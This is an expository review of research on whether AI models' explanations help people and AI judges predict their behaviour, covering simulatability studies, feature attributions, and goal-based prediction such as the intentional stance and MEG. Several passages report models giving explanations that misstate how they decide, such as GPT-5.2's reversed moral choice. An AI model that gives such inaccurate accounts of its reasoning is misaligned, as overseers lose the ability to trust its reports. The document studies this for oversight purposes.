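One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures ignores common words such as "can" and divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. The sparrow and owl questions share "fly" out of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3, as it is for the other two pairs among the sparrow, owl and penguin questions. The parrot question shares no words with the others, so its three pairs score 0. The average over the six pairs is 1/6, and generality is 5/6, or about 0.83.

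Suppose the model had instead explained that all eagles can fly. That implies answers to questions about bald eagles and golden eagles, and the model would probably give both answers, for a precision of 1. But of the four different words in the two questions, two appear in both, so generality is only 0.5. A reader would have learned very little about the model. Precision should be measured together with generality because an explanation can have high precision while implying almost nothing. Hase and Bansal dealt with the same problem by making people answer every item.

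The model may make the penguin error because it doesn't really apply the rule that all birds fly, or because it applies the rule but doesn't classify penguins as birds. Chen and colleagues count both as errors. They told their readers to follow the explanation where it was relevant and fill any gaps with their own knowledge, because checking the model's assumptions about every changed input would take too long.

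The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People read the explanations and inferred the models' answers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether the model explained its answer afterward or reasoned step by step first (*chain of thought*). On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 replaced the human readers and precision was 85% to 93%.

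GPT-4 could make surprising errors. It answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there, but it also answered that pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how factually correct and logical each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). The raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.39, so they weren't just guessing. Developers often train language models to produce text that people approve of. If approval is unrelated to precision, that training may make explanations more convincing without making the model any easier to predict.

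To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. But the study lacks a baseline for how well readers could predict the models' answers without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original yes/no questions correctly, so a well-informed reader who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers might have matched the models' answers almost as often as the study's readers did.

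### Whether models' own explanations help

Mayne and colleagues supplied that baseline for 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In one dataset, the first question describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease, and the second describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. Using existing records avoids the medically impossible patients that automatic edits can produce. Five smaller or cheaper AI models acted as simulators.

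Explanations improved the simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of about 35%. Across all models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

More capable models did not always explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalized gain rose from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest. The proprietary models showed no clear trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 (28%) scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34%).

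These averages include some bad explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five simulators to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would not.

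Moral dilemmas like this produced the lowest normalized gain of the seven datasets, averaging 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse, with a gain of −30%. An overseer who had seen only that model's overall gain of 34% would trust its explanations of moral choices, even though they mislead.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the models answer inconsistently, and no explanation could prevent these. To find out how many there were, the researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. The ideal normalized gain was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore explains only a minority of the errors, and better explanations or better simulators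 could in principle remove many of the others.

### People and AI judges on the same questions

All the simulators in that study were AI models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well, on the same set of yes/no questions that Chen and colleagues had used. They also suspected that the result of a test might depend on how the questions were changed, so they compared questions rewritten freely by AI models with four kinds of controlled edit:

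- replacing a key term with a related one ("Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" instead of "a car")
- changing a quantity word ("Do some birds fly?" instead of "all birds")
- adding a relevant fact to the question
- changing an assumption behind the question, for example by supposing that France has a president and no king

Two AI judges predicted the models' answers first without explanations and then with them. The weaker judge gained about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15.

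When the 28 human participants saw the explanations, their accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, and a normalized gain of about 5% on the scale Mayne and colleagues use. Yet the participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The type of edit affected the scores, but not enough to change this conclusion. People gained between 2 and 6 points on each kind of controlled edit and roughly nothing on the questions that AI models had rewritten. With 100 predictions of each kind, a difference of a few points means little. The starting scores varied far more. Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted 82% of the answers when only a quantity word had changed and 36% when the edit changed an assumption. The first score left little room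 for improvement. Since these were yes/no questions, 36% is worse than chance, so people must have had a consistent wrong idea of how GPT-4 would respond, and its explanations didn't correct it.

Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. A participant who had read that a national program provides free lunches to eligible students could work out how the model would answer when asked whether students are guaranteed lunch. But some explanations contained a striking detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

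The gap between people and AI judges has several possible causes. People had to guess every time, whereas the AI judges seem to have been free to say that they couldn't infer an answer. If these refusals counted as errors, part of the judges' gain may come from answering more often. The judges may also be better at using a long explanation. They were poor substitutes for people here, agreeing with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their readers only had to decide what an explanation logically implies, and had passed a qualifying exam in that task. An AI judge that can stand in for a trained reader following strict rules can still behave quite differently from an ordinary user.

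### Written rationales and feature attributions

An explanation can also come from a *feature attribution* method, which changes or removes parts of the input, measures how the output changes, and ranks the parts by their influence. Because this method tests the model directly, one might expect it to be more reliable than the model's own account.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers, compares the two. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, including some that the passage could not answer. The researchers put each attribution into a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the passage's highest-ranked sentence. An AI judge then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how much each type of explanation of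 one model, Llama 3 8B, raised the share of predictions that each of two judges got exactly right.

| Explanation | GPT-5 mini as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Highest-ranked sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Highest-ranked sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +0.6 |
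| Highest-ranked word alone | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The chain of thought did best with both judges, but the result for attributions is less stable. The gain from the highest-ranked sentence fell by three-quarters with a different judge. With GPT-5 mini, it fell by half when the researchers added a single word, and almost disappeared when another AI model rewrote the evidence in more natural prose. Some of these scores evidently depend on how a particular judge responds to the wording.

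The test's setup may also have favored explanations that quote the passage. The researchers' published prompt for the judge contains both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. In one example, the judge had to predict the model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly switched to "not answerable." A judge that could read the passage might have noticed this on its own.

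Two further experiments suggest that explanations do more than supply missing text. When the researchers replaced the highest-ranked sentence with a random sentence from the passage, the gain fell from 16.9 points to 4.5, so it mattered which sentence the judge saw. They also trained small "student" models to imitate the original models, with and without explanations, and tested them with the passage in view. Chain of thought was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped the students.

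### Where the results disagree

These studies differ on whether a chain of thought is more useful than an explanation written after the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found it several times more useful. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference, as did Hong and Roth. Mayne and colleagues found that, in the Qwen 3 family, the chain of thought was less useful than the explanation the user sees.

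The studies disagree partly because they use the same label for different kinds of text. The reasoning that Mayne and colleagues took from the Qwen models averaged 722 words, more than five times the length of the explanations, and a simulator could easily miss the important point in it. In the passage experiment, the reasoning was about 33 words long and the model was instructed to cite evidence from the text, which would especially help a judge who didn't have the passage. The yes/no questions in the other two studies had no passage to quote, which may be why the two formats performed equally well there.

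The choice of simulator explains much of the variation in the size of the gains. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the three weaker simulators started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points, while the two stronger ones started at 78% and 79% and gained about 5. The weaker simulators still gained more after normalizing by the same formula, at about 34% of what was possible compared with about 23% for the stronger ones. A developer could therefore make a model's explanations look better just by choosing a weaker simulator.

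The weaker simulators were also too ready to predict that a slight change to a question would change the answer, a bias that had little to do with the model they were predicting. Without explanations, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 20%, but a simple warning that small edits often make no difference might have achieved some of that improvement.

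But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. The people in the study by Hong and Roth started lower than any of those five simulators and gained only 2 points. They answered different questions, but people's gains in the older experiments were also small or uncertain. So far, the large and consistent gains have come from AI simulators. Those gains support the claim that explanations contain information about what a model will do, but they are much weaker evidence that a human overseer can use that information.

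The type of task probably matters too. LIME helped people with tabular data but not with film reviews, and the consistent gains that Mayne and colleagues found also came from tabular data. A row in a table has a few named features, so an explanation can identify the one that decides the case, and a reader can easily see whether it has changed. A review may contain a hundred words, and an edit can replace a word the explanation mentioned with one it didn't. But the poor results on moral dilemmas, which also had a few clear features, show that a simple format isn't enough if the model's explanation misstates its rule.

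### How much of the gain is about the particular model

An explanation might help a simulator predict a model by revealing how that model decides, or by giving a sensible argument that would help predict any competent model. Mayne and colleagues separated the two by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then measuring the gain again.

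The swapped explanations worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with swapped ones. Models' own explanations had an advantage in all five families, ranging from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage held even when the swapped explanation came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

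The passage experiment in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* supports the same conclusion. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

An explanation taken from one model can still be true of another. If two models both diagnose heart disease mainly from the type of chest pain, either one's explanation describes both. Swapping explanations can't distinguish this case from one in which the explanation merely helps the simulator think about heart disease. But a swapped explanation is a stricter baseline than no explanation, and a model's own explanation adds only a few points over it.

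## The objection that people and models can predict correctly without understanding

A harbor master with a tide table can tell a captain when the water will be deep enough to enter port without knowing anything about the moon. Sailors used such tables centuries before Newton explained the tides. She would get nearly full marks on a test about tomorrow's high water and might beat a physicist who had no table.

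A person can also predict an AI system's decisions correctly without understanding them. Suppose an overseer keeps a record of every loan application a bank's model has handled and each decision it made. When a tester shows her a new application that closely resembles an old one, she looks up the old decision and predicts the same one. She will do well even on a sample split evenly between approvals and rejections. But if a rejected applicant asks her why, she can only say that the model has rejected similar people before.

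Baselines and balanced samples don't answer this objection. They remove the credit for predictions that require no knowledge of the model, but the overseer with the record knows a lot about what the model does without knowing why it does it.

An overseer can predict a model's decisions well by relying on a correlation, without knowing what causes them. Suppose the model rejects people with large debts, and most people with large debts in this town happen to rent their homes. An overseer who thinks the model rejects renters will usually predict correctly. But she may then advise a rejected applicant to buy a house, and the mortgage will add to the debts that led the model to reject him.

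### People who predicted a feed with the wrong theory

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, collected both predictions and theories from a large group of people. They wanted to know which algorithms people can learn to predict, and they claim that people can do so if and only if the algorithm meets three conditions:

- *Available*: the concept behind it comes easily to mind. "Most likes" does, but "highest proportion of commas" doesn't.
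- *Compact*: people can treat it as a single idea. "Engagement" can cover likes, views and replies, but nobody has one idea that covers views, toxicity and factual tone.
- *Aligned*: the algorithm applies the concept as a person would. An algorithm that ranks posts by likes after adding random noise to the counts fails this condition.

One algorithm ranked posts by using the language model GPT-4o to rate how factual each one sounded. A person can predict the ranking by judging the posts herself, without any idea how GPT-4o works.

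The researchers assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms for ranking a social media feed, about 50 people to each. Participants saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with highly ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom, but no description of the algorithm. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, for a series of pairs, first with feedback and then without. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

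Participants averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other twenty. Even the hardest of the five had an average of 79.6%, compared with 61.6% for the easiest of the twenty. People mostly failed to predict some simple algorithms, such as those that counted commas or first-person pronouns.

This is good evidence that a familiar concept matters more than simple code. But 25 algorithms can't support a claim as strong as "if and only if", especially since the researchers classified the algorithms themselves and invented some odd ones to fill every category. Alignment also nearly guarantees success by definition. If you know which concept an algorithm uses and it applies the concept as you do, your predictions will match its output, though working out the concept is harder.

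After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers graded each description against the real rule. People whose descriptions fully matched the rule averaged 97.5% on the predictions, those with a strong match averaged 90%, and those with no match averaged 55%. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or more even though their descriptions matched weakly or not at all.

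One participant was trying to predict an algorithm that combined likes, retweets and views in a ratio. She put the post with fewer words on top and got 87% right. Two others had an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns. They ranked posts lower if the posts were 15, 16 or 17 days old, and their predictions were almost perfect. The feedback during practice can't have corrected these people, because their predictions kept turning out to be right.

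#### What a high score says about one person

Eight percent is a large share compared with the few people in this experiment who understood their algorithm. It is about 100 of the 1,250 participants, and only 133 gave a description that matched strongly or fully. Even if all 133 scored at least 80%, about 100 of the 233 high scorers, or 43%, had a poor or wrong account of the rule.

The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test for a rare disease. About 9% of the people without a good description scored high. If half of the participants had known the rule and all scored high, and 9% of the rest had also scored high, people who didn't know the rule would have made up only about 8% of the high scorers. A score of 80% is therefore much better evidence of understanding when the rule is easy to find than when almost nobody finds it.

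The figure of 43% probably overstates how many people were badly wrong. In every pair of posts the researchers compared, ranking by likes gave the same order as ranking by retweets, replies or views. Many people who had the likes algorithm mentioned one of these other counts, which made no difference to their predictions. A few others may have guessed well or described a good theory badly.

In a smaller experiment, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between predicting an AI's decisions and knowing its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes how they showed people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted roughly where to look. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions. When asked what the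 AI was looking for, 12 of the 23 named the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern.

### AI simulators that do the task themselves

AI simulators can also predict a model's outputs by solving the original task themselves. Hase and Bansal blocked this shortcut for people by balancing the model's right and wrong outputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues used the same precaution with AI simulators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) and found that it wasn't enough.

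They repeated and extended the procedure of *ConSim* (2025), in which a language model, the simulator, replaces the human participant. In the full version, the simulator reads 20 texts with the labels a classifier gave them, then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The texts included film reviews, news articles and short biographies from which the classifier had to identify the person's occupation. Some simulators also received explanations, which were highlighted words, lists of concepts the classifier had learned, or reasons written by a language model.

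The researchers first gave the simulators only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples of what the classifier did. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets the simulators scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

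They also checked whether explanations changed the simulators' predictions. On average, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, even when one version contained only the task and the class names. On one set of film reviews, simulators with no examples gave the true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier on only about half of the reviews, because they classified the reviews on their own instead of predicting the classifier's output.

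The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to a simulator's average score. One method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as concepts that counted toward the label "dentist." Another listed only concepts that counted against it, with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor." With one simulator, both methods averaged 71.2% on a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the simulator to copy the classifier even when it disagreed generally lowered its scores.

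For three of the four simulators, the concept lists usually raised average scores of about 64% to 68% by one to three percentage points. Highlighted words reliably helped only one of these three, and written reasons helped none. All the explanations lowered the average score of the fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest gains came when the classes were emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. A simulator is less likely to get these right on its own, so the explanation helps more.

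Poché and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little useful information, and they covered only the earlier examples, not the text whose label the simulator had to predict. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering. Mayne and colleagues gave their simulators an explanation of a closely related case and found larger gains. The shortcut is therefore a proven risk for tests built like *ConSim*, which is a reason to check other tests for it.

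#### What this means for replacing people with models

Subtracting a baseline can make a good explanation look useless. If the simulator already predicts well without the explanation, adding it will barely improve the predictions.

*ConSim* tries to prevent the shortcut by hiding the class names. The simulator has to choose between labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so it can't answer "surgeon." Poché and colleagues tested this with a fake explanation that linked each anonymous label to its real name. It contained nothing about how the classifier decides, but its average score was about 2 points above the best genuine method and 14 points above no explanation. A researcher who judged explanations by their gain over a baseline would have ranked the fake one first. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a fake in every test with hidden names, as well as using more cases where the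 classifier is wrong and tasks that the simulator can't easily solve.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defends the use of a trained simulator by citing earlier evidence that simulator scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful explanations are. That evidence may not carry over to a new simulator or task. Three of Poché and colleagues' simulators agreed on about 85% of predictions, but this agreement could come from a shared shortcut as easily as from reliability. Hong and Roth ran their test with both people and AI judges, and a researcher drawing conclusions about human overseers should do the same.

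### Whether good predictors make better decisions

An overseer predicts what a system will do to decide when to rely on it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether a prediction test identifies the explanations that help with that decision.

People in the experiments saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it recognized. In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, people saw the AI's answer and judged the meal themselves.

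People correctly predicted the AI's output 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so this result alone would suggest that the two kinds work equally well. The 65 people who made decisions with explanations also did about equally well with both kinds when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists. Most of the people predicting the AI's output preferred the similar meals, while most of those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists, even though these had left them worse at catching the AI's errors.

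The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The study shows that a prediction test can miss a difference between explanations that matters for decisions. It doesn't show that someone who predicts an AI well will use it badly, because different people did the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differ because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, while someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer.

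In an earlier series of experiments, the same people did both tasks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a formula that used only two features, and others saw a longer formula or none, but the model's price for each apartment was the same whichever they saw. People who saw the short formula predicted the model's prices best. They were no more likely than the others to follow the model, although it was more accurate than they were.

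People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it greatly overpriced unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that all the numbers kept people from noticing the odd layout. When a later experiment added a note pointing it out, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. Like the 737 pilots who knew how the autothrottle worked but didn't use that knowledge, these people seem to have needed a prompt at the right moment.

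Later research mostly supports the explanation about attention. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. These helped people catch the AI's errors but didn't clearly improve decisions overall. It concluded that prediction tests, which also force people to think about the AI, probably give more optimistic results than real decisions would. This study also used a single task with little at stake. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), found that researchers still hadn't made clear how such tests relate to real use.

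Baer and colleagues regard helping people predict an AI as a minimum requirement for an explanation. They argue that an explanation that fails to do this in a controlled test is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an explanation can sometimes improve a decision without helping with prediction. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone shown photographs of fries as similar meals can reject that answer, even if she can't predict how the AI will classify the next plate.

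### How far the replies succeed

A defender of prediction tests can admit that a tide table explains nothing and still argue that a captain needs nothing more. Popowski and colleagues take this view of mental models. You can set a refrigerator's controls correctly without understanding how it cools, and someone who scrolls through a feed for fun can manage with the rule that popular posts come first. Someone who wants others to see her post needs to know more. If the feed ranks posts only by likes, asking her friends to retweet hers won't help, even if retweet counts have predicted the ranking well so far.

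An overseer usually has to notice when the system goes wrong and decide what to change. Popowski and colleagues themselves say that detecting errors often requires some knowledge of how an algorithm works inside. A partial model is therefore enough for relying on a system in routine cases, but often not for correcting it.

Changing the inputs is a better answer to the lookup-table argument. A loan application with just 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled in about a million ways, and a short text has far more possible versions than anyone could record. An overseer who correctly predicts the results for many newly written applications can't be looking them all up, so she must have found some pattern in the model's behavior.

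A pattern that gives correct predictions may still be the wrong one. People who relied on posts being 15 to 17 days old would probably predict wrongly on posts from another month, because that pattern was an accident of the sample. Likes and retweets tend to rise together in any month, so a tester would have to edit the counts to separate them, and she will do this only if she suspects that someone has confused the two. Changing the inputs therefore rules out the wrong theories that the tester has thought of and some that rest on accidents of the sample, but never all wrong theories.

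Comparing scores with and without an explanation controls well for what the simulator already knew, but it can't show what the simulator learned from the explanation. An explanation that taught people to rank short posts first would have raised their scores on the ratio algorithm, just as Poché and colleagues' fake explanation raised scores when class names were hidden.

Asking people for their reasons reveals more about what they learned, but the answers can mislead. In Baer and colleagues' study, 12 of the 14 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and named the rule also predicted at least 80% of the decisions. A correct reason was therefore a good sign, but a wrong one was a weaker sign of ignorance, since people may find it hard to describe a shape they have learned to recognize. A correct reason meant less when the heatmaps were slightly misplaced, as only 8 of the 17 people who gave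 one predicted that well. Asking people whether they understand is no substitute for asking for their reasons. Among those who saw the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

Both research teams could grade the reasons because they had written the rules themselves. With a learned model, a tester has to turn each reason into a prediction and test it, for instance by sending the bank's model an application from a renter with no debts.

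## The case for predicting a system from its goals

Tests of pilots and of explanations usually involve predicting what a system will do next. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is often the wrong thing to predict about a capable system. They think an observer should work out what the system is trying to achieve and predict the outcome, even if she can't name any of the steps leading to it.

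### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. One who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will work as its makers intended. A pilot does this when she expects the autothrottle to stop moving the levers at 64 knots, though she knows nothing about its circuits. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would achieve those goals if those beliefs were true.

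People take the intentional stance toward each other all the time. If a colleague wants to be on time for a meeting and believes it starts at three, you can predict she will leave her desk just before three. If someone has told her it starts at four, she will probably miss most of it. To make the same predictions from the physical stance, you would have to track the state of her brain.

Predicting a system from its goals doesn't commit the observer to any view about what goes on inside it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Dennett as holding that we may attribute mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

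Goals help predict some systems more than others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three kinds of example from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper's third example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. "It wants to win at Go" takes six words, while a mechanical description of the network that chooses its moves would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

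### A stronger player's next move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, applied this way of thinking to systems that are better than the observer at some task. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a chess game between the champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the move that looked best to him, whichever of them was playing, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

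A next-move test would miss some of what an observer knows about a chess player. Suppose a tester measures how accurately he predicts one player's moves, then tells him that the player is Kasparov and measures again. His guesses don't change, so his gain over the baseline is zero, and the tester would conclude that the information taught him nothing. If she had asked him who would win, the information would have greatly improved his prediction.

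The same thing happens when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will end up at the airport, even though you can't predict whether he will turn left or right at the next intersection. You could make the same prediction if he lived in another part of town and had to take a different route. You only need to know that he wants you to catch your flight and that he can find the way.

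A score for predicting a player's next move reveals little about what an observer understands of that player. Suppose an observer is about to play Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and before each of its moves he estimates how likely every legal move is. Suppose also that a second player picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer would make the same predictions for both opponents, so no test of his next-move predictions could distinguish his beliefs about them. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and can reasonably hope to beat the random player.

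Researchers call this combination of doubt about the moves and confidence about the result *Vingean uncertainty*. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he couldn't write about a character far more intelligent than any human. If the observer could predict all of Deep Blue's moves, he could play as well as Deep Blue by making them himself. So a person can't predict every move of a system that is better at the task than he is. The exceptions are simple games such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best move.

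The observer should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways depending on the opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, he should suspect that it has found something he missed and lower his hopes of winning, whereas the same move from the random player should raise them. A pilot who wrongly predicts the autothrottle has probably found a gap in her knowledge, but a wrong prediction about Deep Blue may just confirm what the observer already believed. However, if he attributes every odd move to brilliance, he won't notice a malfunction until the game is over.

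Predicting outcomes has other drawbacks for an overseer. A chess game offers dozens of chances to check a prediction of the next move but only one to check a prediction of who wins. An overseer who has to step in before something goes wrong can't always wait for the result. She may also care how the system gets there. For example, you can be sure your friend will get you to the airport on time without knowing whether he will run a red light.

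A predictable outcome doesn't prove that a system is intelligent, either. Someone commenting on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, whatever path it takes. Another replied that you could work out where the ball would finish from the odds of each bounce, without mentioning a goal, whereas the observer can't work out who will win from his odds for each of Kasparov's moves. The driver also differs from the pinball because he finds another route when a road is closed, while a ball whose hole is blocked comes to rest somewhere else.

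A third commenter argued that a thermostat also deals with obstacles. It holds a room at 20 °C whatever the weather, and you can predict the temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. Predicting from a goal works for anything that adjusts its actions to reach a result, including some simple machines.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues used a calculation to choose between stances. They compared two kinds of explanation for the path of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons.

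A *device*'s next move depends only on the kind of cell it faces and on its last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An *agent* has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a shortest route to it. Both kinds of explanation allow for occasional mistakes.

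The researchers gave the two kinds equal odds at the start and applied Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

Each term on the right is an average over all explanations of that kind. An explanation's probability for a path is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each move in turn, so the calculation compares how well two theories predict a long series of next moves. The odds in the table follow from the researchers' published probabilities.

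| Path | Favored explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction to walls would be unlikely to lead there. A system's behavior can therefore be predicted well from its goal even if the system isn't good at pursuing it.

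The result depends on which explanations the researchers allow. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When each agent on the list could have only one goal, the calculation strongly favored the device explanation. When agents could occasionally change their minds, it favored the agent explanation by an even larger margin. On another path, the triangle followed the walls, and the calculation classed it as a device. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the calculation didn't consider a goal that an observer might have suggested, avoiding walls.

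### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use random guessing as the baseline instead of a rule. They measure how much better than this baseline you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, and they call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

The goal is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. In the main example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

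The assumption that the mouse wants cheese doesn't say how often it will go the right way, since it may be clumsy. The researchers therefore prepare one prediction for each average level of success that the mouse could have. Each prediction is as random as it can be at that level; *entropy* is the measure of this randomness. If you assume only that the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, you have no reason to predict that it also prefers the left. They then select the prediction that best matches what the mouse really does, and subtract the score of a random guess:

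MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log₂ *q*(*d* | *s*) − log₂ (1/*n*) ) ]

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the option the system chooses, and *n* is the number of options. *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that a prediction gives to that choice. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over how it actually behaves. For a single decision, the predictions have the form

*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d′*, *s*))

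where *U*(*d*, *s*) is the average utility of option *d* in situation *s*, and the sum covers all the options. The number β describes how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

Take a system that chooses between two options and picks the one with the higher utility 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that option a probability of 0.9. (With utilities of +1 and −1, this means setting β to about 1.1.) The score is

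0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

A system that picks the better of two options half the time scores zero, because assuming it has the goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss. A system that always picks the better option scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example, which goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, scores about 0.28 bits.

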